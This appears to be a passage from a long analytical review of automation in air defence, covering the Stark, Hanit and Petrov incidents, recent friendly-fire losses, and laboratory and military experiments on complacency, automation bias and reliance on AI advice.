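Automation may have contributed to both airliner shootdowns simply by allowing a few people to fire without involving anyone who knew what the target was, rather than by making crews complacent. A Buk launcher or a Tor can track a target and guide a missile to it without other vehicles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were similarly isolated, although they had a radio link through another battery.

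### Stark and Hanit: defences that did not fire

An air-defence crew can also fail by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. According to Bode and Watts, the ship's crew had observed the jet for an hour and the captain had decided not to engage it.

The ship had a Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode, but the crew had left it on standby. An operator had also reportedly silenced an alarm on the equipment that detects hostile radars because it sounded so often. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the ship's officers for failing to recognise the threat and use the defences they had. Even in automatic mode, the Phalanx might not have stopped the attack, because it was mounted near the stern and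 the ship's structure blocked its view ahead.

In July 2006, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit with an anti-ship missile off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship's automatic missile defences were not active. The Israeli military's inquiry attributed this largely to the belief that Hezbollah had no such missile. Officers had also reportedly worried that the defences might fire at Israeli aircraft nearby. If so, the crew left them off partly to avoid the kind of accident Patriot crews had caused in Iraq three years earlier.

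Algorithm aversion does not describe either case well. Both crews left automatic defences off because they did not expect an attack, not because they had rejected an accurate warning from them. The silenced alarm on Stark is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, but the officers already knew that the jet was there. Both cases show that an automatic defence still depends on people to decide whether to switch it on, often before any threat is visible.

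Efforts to prevent one kind of failure can make the other more likely. After the attack on Stark, the U.S. Navy gave its captains in the Gulf much more freedom to fire. Just over a year later, under those looser rules, the crew of Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The rules made it easier for a captain to act on the altitude and IFF errors, though they did not cause those errors.

### Petrov's false alarm

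On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's role was closer to that of a decision-support system's user, since his report affected what his superiors would believe. He was not operating a weapon and could not order a counterattack. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the new satellites.

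These were good reasons to doubt even a fairly reliable machine. Suppose a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

chance that an alarm is real = 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

The real chance of an attack in the tense autumn of 1983 may have been higher, and nobody knew the satellites' false-alarm rate. But Petrov compared the alarm with other evidence, so his decision was not algorithm aversion. The operator who shot down PS752 tried to make a similar check but fired without waiting for an answer.

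Petrov's success is weak evidence that people will catch such errors. He later said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have reported the warning as genuine. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, mostly from participants' recollections, so there is less documentary evidence for his reasoning than for the decisions aboard Vincennes.

### Friendly fire between aircraft

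People also attack friendly aircraft even when no highly automated weapon chooses the target. On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, three U.S. F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

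That phrase suggests missiles fired from the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes unnamed people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former American pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the U.S. Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September. The listing confirms the type of incident but does not explain why the jets were misidentified.

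The U.S. military has released even less about an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. It is unclear whether anything struck the jet, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026), although the headline *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) might suggest a direct hit. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way.

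Neither incident has a demonstrated link to automation. Fighter pilots also rely on radar and IFF, so investigators may still find that misleading information from these systems contributed. But if a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15Es, mixed traffic and fear of attack may have been enough to cause the mistake. Iranian drones had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. Similar conditions existed in most of the air-defence shootdowns, which makes it harder to tell how much automation contributed.

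### Eroded control or poor acquisition

Bode and Watts argue that automation has made human control "meaningless" in two ways. In a given engagement, operators may have too little time and understanding to deliberate. Over time, each upgrade moves another task to the machine, and militaries come to accept the smaller human role as normal. Crews and commanders establish this norm through practice, so no government has to announce it.

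Bode and Watts draw on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it, which is hardly enough time for a person to weigh the evidence. Bode and Watts also object when officials blame an accident on "human error", because this can leave the most junior person responsible for how others designed and deployed the system. Iran's focus on the Tor operator fits that criticism well.

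The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. To show that control has declined, researchers would need to compare crews' decisions before and after automation, or on more and less automated systems, and the cases don't allow this. The operating modes of the Tor and Buk are unknown, and the crew of Vincennes made their main errors themselves. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after following it closely enough to see its lights. Bode and Watts consider this a similar case, but it shows that officers and pilots can misidentify an airliner even when a person is looking directly at it.

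In *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, 2024/25), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead blames the way militaries acquire software. If officials fix the requirements years in advance and operators try the system only near the end of development, developers learn about confusing displays and unrealistic tasks only when changes are already expensive. The causes of an accident may therefore predate the crew's training and the commander's decision to deploy the weapon. Perrow and the high-reliability theorists focus more on how organisations run a technology once they have it.

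The Vincennes case supports Ding's argument, since sailors who tried the large displays in realistic exercises might have complained that the displays did not show altitude. The Patriot case supports it only in part, because the Army had test results and Hawley's warnings before the 2003 war but did not act on them. Giving users a way to report problems is therefore not enough unless somebody has the authority and money to fix them.

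The argument is harder to apply to PS752. Iran bought its Tor systems from Russia, and its crews presumably had little influence over the design. An automatic check of the vehicle's alignment might have prevented the shootdown, but no inquiry has shown that crews had asked for one. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner without any new software or feedback from users.

Ding's explanation and Bode and Watts's are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If Ding is right, involving operators earlier should reduce mistaken attacks even when automation stays at the same level. If Bode and Watts are right, a better interface will help only up to a point, because the operator will still have too small a role and too little time. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators are able to scrutinise the system's choices. Researchers could test both explanations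 by comparing equally automated weapons whose developers involved users to different degrees, then checking whether any remaining errors increased as operators' time and tasks were reduced.

### Uncounted engagements

Case reports rarely allow such comparisons because they begin with something going wrong. Suppose crews using one system make five mistaken attacks in 1,000 encounters, and crews using another make two in 100. The first system will produce more inquiries, although its error rate is 0.5% and the other's is 2%. A list of accidents includes the mistaken attacks but not the total number of encounters, which is needed to calculate these rates.

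Safe encounters easily go unrecorded. Nine other flights left the airport before PS752 that day, eight of them after Iran had launched its missiles at Iraq, and investigators examined those departures only because the next flight, PS752, was shot down. Idle defences are just as hard to count. An inquiry will record that a ship's crew left its Phalanx on standby if a missile hits the ship, but not if the voyage is uneventful. Secrecy further distorts the list of known cases, since a military can hide a near miss more easily than the wreckage of an airliner.

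Features that accidents share can also be misleading. Suppose eight of ten crews that made mistaken attacks had no data link. Whether this matters depends on how many crews that made no mistaken attacks also had no link.

relative odds of a mistaken attack = (8 ÷ 2) ÷ (other crews without a link ÷ other crews with one)

The odds of a mistaken attack were four times as high for crews without a link if half of the crews that made no mistaken attack also lacked one, but no different if eight in ten did. The accident reports would look the same in both cases. This problem applies to isolation, automatic mode, poor training and every other factor that investigators repeatedly find.

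### Judging decisions after the outcome

Investigators also know how the encounter ended. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, and tended to think they would have foreseen it. Investigators can make the same mistake when they pick out the few correct readings a crew ignored among the many it had to process.

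Judgements of these decisions depend partly on how events turned out. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have had the same evidence at the time, but his decision would now look reckless. The captain of Stark would look sensible if the Iraqi jet had turned for home. The Government of Canada may be right that Iranian commanders missed "numerous opportunities" to correct the Tor's alignment, but staff at a centre that had just cleared several airliners safely might have seen no reason to look for a fault.

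Investigators cannot rank causes by asking whether the accident would have happened without each one. PS752 would probably have survived if the crew had aligned the vehicle, if the message had reached the centre, if the operator had waited, or if Iran had closed the airspace. Because the accident probably depended on each of these factors, Iran could emphasise the operator, Canada the command system, and Bode and Watts the division of work between person and machine. Their choice depends partly on which cause they think somebody should have changed.

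Militaries could reduce both problems if they kept recordings like those from Vincennes for routine operations too. Reviewers could study a random sample of encounters without being told how each one ended. They could then count how often crews misidentified a track but did not fire, and judge each decision by what the crew could see at the time.

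## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and imperfect aids

Experimenters can count every encounter, including those that go well, which accident investigators can rarely do. They can assign people at random to work with or without a machine, and choose in advance when the machine will fail. If the people with the machine do worse on the same events, the machine is very probably the reason.

### Steady automation and missed failures

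*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

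After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with steady performance were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose performance changed. Some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout, so high reliability can't fully explain the difference. People may have more reason to check a machine whose performance keeps changing.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency is largely a way of dividing attention. Checking a machine that is usually right takes time away from steering, so some neglect is sensible until the machine fails.

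The result seems to conflict with the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, in which people with little to watch became ineffective after about half an hour. But each session in the experiment lasted only 30 minutes, so it would have ended about when that decline sets in. An operator at a quiet screen may therefore fail to check because of boredom, while a crew in battle may fail because they are busy with other tasks. Giving the bored operator extra duties could relieve the boredom but leave too little attention for checking.

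### Following an aid that people know is faulty

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to help them monitor a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the experiment. Each of the 80 student participants used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They had to respond to 100 events over eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each.

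Half the students had an aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. It missed six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that was inconsistent with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right, so any student who checked those instruments would have known what to do.

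| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. General inattention would have affected both groups, so the difference is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions. Commission errors were also very common. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. These errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

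Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. The experiment is easy to misread as showing that people do better without such aids. The abstract of the 1999 paper describes the unaided students as having outperformed the others, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the disparity should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

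These figures give a rough estimate of how unreliable the aid could have been before it stopped helping. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per ordinary event and reduced them by about 0.52 per faulty event.

break-even share of faulty events = 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.52) = 20%

The aid was faulty on 12% of events, so it was worth having if every error counts the same. If an error on a faulty event mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an error on an ordinary event (11.2 ÷ 6.2), the students would have been better off without the aid. In air defence, where a faulty event may be a friendly jet that the software labels as a missile, the appropriate weight could be much higher. The estimate assumes that students would have relied just as much on a worse aid. It also slightly understates the aid's value, because Skitka counted any response to the six silent events, even a wrong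 one, as noticing.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It gave correct notice of 94% of events and correct instructions 94% of the time, but on average they put both figures at about 82% or slightly less. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Correcting a crew's beliefs about a system's reliability may therefore do little by itself to prevent this error. The attention the students saved also brought no visible benefit, since they tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult.

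In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Automation bias affected novices and experts, individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Simple practice did not overcome complacency.

### Information and recommendations

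Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared types of decision aid in a simulated task of identifying and engaging aircraft. Some participants received status information, which identified the aircraft, some received a recommendation on what to do about it, and some received both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least among participants who received only status information.

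Someone who receives only information still has to make the decision, so he has a reason to check the rest of the evidence. A recommendation lets him skip that step. The distinction is less clear in a real weapon system. Patriot's "hostile" label is formally information, but when the rules permit firing at any track labeled hostile, it is close to a recommendation to shoot.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked eighteen people to match enemy targets with the friendly units that should attack them. One form of automation organised the information, and three others gave different degrees of help with the decision. The experimenters also varied how often the automation was right.

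People worked faster with correct automation than by hand. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. When it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it could have failed to detect a moderate difference between the aids at the lower reliability. The result for the more reliable automation matters more for weapons, since no military would knowingly field an identification system that was often wrong.

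### How many missiles one person can supervise

Operators can retarget some versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, so one operator may have to decide which of several missiles to divert. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a 2004 experiment in which Cummings and Guerlain had people supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. New targets appeared every four minutes at the slow pace and every two minutes at the fast one.

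Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 at both rates of target arrival. This suggests that the number of missiles mattered more than how quickly new targets arrived, at least within this range. The participants only supervised and replanned and did not steer the missiles by hand, so automating the flying had not removed the limit on how much one person could manage.

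Cummings and colleagues report that studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. They warn that the results are narrow, and that the point of overload depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace and the operator's training. A threshold of 16 would be a poor guide for Patriot, whose operators may have seconds rather than minutes to deal with each missile.

More automation can reduce this load, but it may also hide what the operator needs to check. In preliminary work by Cummings and Bruni, military personnel compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed the details with little filtering, and the other summarised them graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. Users generally thought that the detailed display created too much work, but that the graphical one did not show enough for them to understand the problem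 fully. These are opinions, not measurements of how well the users chose, but designers of targeting software face the same choice between showing more detail and reducing workload.

### Identification aids for soldiers

Researchers in Canada studied a small-scale version of IFF, in which a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet and reports "unknown" if it gets no valid reply.

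Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, with and without an automated identification aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot, separate from the ability to tell friend from enemy. Like a missing reply on a warship, an "unknown" response from the aid is strong evidence of an enemy only if the aid is reliable, so a person who uses the aid well should be readier to shoot after an "unknown" when the aid is more reliable.

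People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than people who had to work it out. The experiment resembles the shift change on Gettysburg, where the new team did not know that IFF was failing. Telling them would probably have helped, although, unlike the experimenters, nobody on the ship could have given them an exact failure rate.

Even so, reliance on the aid correlated with trust in it, but not with belief about its reliability. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the wider Canadian project and similarly concludes that users' trust guided how much they used a system, but did not necessarily match how good the system was. A third experiment in the project found that people also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display itself showed the aid's reliability.

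### Pooled results

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine performed. More automation clearly improved performance while the machine worked, and usually reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness, and people performed worse when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which agrees with the results of Crocoll and Coury and of Rovira and colleagues.

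Patriot's semi-automatic mode is past that boundary because its ranked queue is a recommendation. The pooled result is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size, because Onnasch and colleagues combined the statistical significance of effects from very different tasks.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that it could combine tasks scored in different ways. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision rather than in tasks that involved creating something.

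Combining a person with an AI tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI alone was better, the person tended to make the result worse. People in these experiments were apparently better at deciding when to use a weaker AI than at knowing when to leave a stronger one alone. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so cases in which the person makes the result worse are probably more common now.

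A machine's higher average score doesn't establish that removing the person is always best. Vaccaro and colleagues could see from the results whether the human or the machine performed better, but a commander has to choose before a war whose conditions may not resemble the tests. Average scores also don't reflect how much worse it is to attack an airliner than to miss a drone.

### Time pressure and the effort of checking

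The evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is inconsistent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. The researchers also tested the effect with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

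The AI made the experts more accurate overall and helped offset the harm time pressure had done in the first round. But the experts also abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies had found. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate, but it did not make them more frequent.

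Psychologists measure such movement with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is roughly reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the expert's own estimate. People usually give others' advice a weight of only about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more so under time pressure. On average, then, the experts were not following the AI blindly, but a person who gives advice a sensible weight in general can still be misled when it is wrong.

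Some of the 7% may not be automation bias, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes replace a good answer with a bad one by chance. The experts always worked alone first, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens. The comparison between hurried and unhurried judgements is less affected, since each round included both.

Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or more confident when working alone, but more if they felt more confident while using it. For a weapon crew, this means an operator's confidence in a judgement made with an aid is poor evidence that he has checked it, since he may be confident only because the display matches his own view.

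The difficulty of checking may explain some of the disagreement among experiments. Much of the earlier research linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, as Parasuraman and colleagues had found with complacency. But Rosbach and colleagues note that Lyell and others found it in people with only one task, and suggest that complicated checks may themselves cause it. Anyone who looked could easily see the malfunctions in the 1993 simulation, but to check a Patriot label, an operator may have to consult a flight schedule, call another unit and judge whether an aircraft's path makes sense. An operator with no other task could still accept the label because checking it takes too long.

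Automated decision aids may be easier to check when they are more transparent. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which greater transparency improved people's use of the aids' advice, but feedback meant to correct their trust did not.

### How far the results apply to a missile crew

Experiments can show that a particular kind of aid causes a particular kind of error, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a weapon crew will make it. The students in Skitka's experiment encountered a faulty event about every five and a half minutes, while Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 fired at two false missile tracks in a month. People who see frequent failures have more reason to stay alert, so laboratory results probably understate how easily a crew would miss the first failure.

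Experiments in which failures are rare need many participants, because each person can be surprised for the first time only once and so provides a single observation. Estimating a true miss rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 people, each of whom might have to watch a working machine for hours. That is possible with students but expensive with qualified air-defence crews.

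The reliance on students is less of a problem because Parasuraman and Manzey found the same effects in experts. Experience may still change the size of these effects, as it did among the pathologists. The students also did not face lethal stakes, whose influence is harder to guess. A crew might check more carefully because a mistake could kill an allied pilot, or fire sooner because a missile could kill the crew.

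Sessions of an hour or two also leave out much of what went wrong in the accidents, such as weeks of intermittent faults, poor handovers and long shifts in which nothing happened. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always right, so a student who followed the aid when it contradicted them had clearly made an error. No air-defence crew has such an instrument. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the label against, so even a student who never trusted the aid might have done no better in their place.

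## Experiments with cadets and soldiers using AI advice

Most people in the laboratory experiments were students or civilians. Researchers have since given similar tasks to officer cadets, serving soldiers and senior officers, with advice that appeared to come from AI. These groups deferred to the machine less than the laboratory results would suggest, and in the largest experiment they trusted it less than they trusted a human analyst.

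### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

In 2022 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment that they later repeated at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

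In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In the other rounds, the teammate was unavailable and participants could not change their answer.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports results from 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more background tended to over-rely on it, and this levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject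 overestimate how well they understand it.

"Background" combined what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it, and whether they had used it or written code. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so despite the large sample, there is little evidence about how experts behave.

The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between people who know about AI and people who don't. If knowledge is the cause, a short introductory course could make a wary crew over-reliant. Such a course also wouldn't teach a crew the faults of their particular system. No general course could have told the crew of Gettysburg that their IFF was failing, which they needed to know.

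### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe repeating the study at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a very small bonus mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a visual guide. The first two rows below give the published percentages. The last two rows assume that half of the advice was wrong, as the random design implies.

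| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all trials | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when advice was right, share of all trials | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Did not switch when advice was right, share of right-advice trials | 229 of about 258 (89%) | 718 of about 796 (90%) |

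Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians (3.9% versus 9.0% of trials). These published rates include trials in which the advice was right, and leaving those trials out roughly doubles both rates.

Kahn and colleagues did this in a regression that also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. The resulting rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, almost the same as those from simple division in the table. The rates rose because the regression covered fewer trials, not because of the adjustments. The higher figures are more useful to a commander, who needs to know how often a wrong recommendation would mislead the crew. The cadets' figure is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

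### What the aversion figure counts

The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who had already given the right answer and then received the same answer from the algorithm had no reason to switch, and so wasn't counted as following the advice.

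The number of trials suggests that the aversion figure includes such people. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice.

expected easier trials with AI advice = 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for cadets, and 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for civilians

The published totals, 516 and 1,592, are what we would expect if they covered every such trial, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. That would explain why "aversion" occurs in about nine of every ten trials with correct advice.

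Accuracy in the practice rounds gives a rough estimate of how often people rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and civilians in 52%. If their first answers were equally accurate in the main experiment, cadets began with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 trials with correct advice. The other 59 would have begun with a wrong answer, and cadets ignored the advice in about 30 of them, or half. By the same calculation, civilians ignored correct advice in about 304 of the 382 trials they began with a wrong answer, or 80%.

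This is only a guess, because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit. But it shows that cadets could be much less averse to the algorithm than the other group, even though the two figures, 44.4% and 45.1%, are nearly identical. The paper also reports that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Much of that difference probably comes from counting people who already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

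The civilians' practice score also raises doubt about the automation-bias result. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so they had good reason to take advice from an algorithm that had supposedly been tested extensively. Some of their errors may therefore have come from a sensible decision to accept help. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so lack of skill probably does not explain the whole gap.

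Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes shootdown as a real case of algorithm aversion. They write that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. The Navy's inquiry does not support this, because Aegis never labelled the aircraft as an airliner.

### Training, selection or the passing of three years

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, a distinction that ought to matter. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to them. Neither distinction had a clear effect on the civilians. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

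Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions may be responsible. If so, it would qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But the academy selects its cadets, and nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. Cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the regression controlled for being a cadet. This weakens the case that education about AI made the difference.

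The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. But willingness to believe an algorithm might well depend on that knowledge, and by 2025 many cadets had probably seen a chatbot give a wrong answer in a confident tone. The civilians came from all nine countries, so the groups differed in nationality too. American students of the cadets' age, surveyed in the same year, would have been a better comparison group.

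The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong label might still overlook an aircraft the software failed to flag.

### Strike approvals in the Israeli military

The largest experiments with soldiers concern a decision-support system. For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of a targeting system in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

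*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the difference between human and machine sources disappeared.

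The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), where a reader added a summary. According to that reader, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. The reader also wrote that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this summary is accurate, some of the variation in approvals had little to do with who or what recommended the strike.

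The comparison shows which adviser people prefer, but it can't by itself show whether they rely on either one too much. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recommended strikes are justified, whether an analyst or a machine recommends them. Officers approve 90 of the analyst's recommendations and 80 of the machine's. They trust the machine less, yet at least 20 of the strikes they approve on its advice are unjustified. To measure automation bias as this literature usually defines it, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and how often people accept the wrong ones.

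A preference for human advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the machine is the more reliable adviser. Officers may also have good reason to prefer a person, because they can question an analyst about a doubtful source but may not be able to question a machine.

The effect of the added detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. The abstract describes participants' evaluations as more thoughtful, and the detail may have helped them check each recommendation. But people may also become more willing to approve a strike simply because it comes with reasons. That would do harm when the recommendation is wrong, so designers who add explanations need to test them on both good and bad recommendations.

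### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment on vision AI more closely resembled operating a weapon. Vision AI is software that detects and tracks objects in a video feed and labels those in its library, such as vehicles or people. The Australian Army Research Centre says it is increasingly common in military settings.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In August and September 2024, each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came near the soldiers. The trainees could aim and shoot with a mouse, but their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a gun in some clips and a harmless camera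 or phone in others. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. Wrong ones did not noticeably mislead the trainees, and right ones did not noticeably help them. What the person was carrying mattered far more in the series of clips that used a rifle and a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, which turns a score into a probability, they imply these results for the clearer footage:

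chance of a correct decision with a rifle = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.84 + 1.72)) ≈ 93%

chance of a correct decision with a camera = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.84 − 1.72)) ≈ 29%

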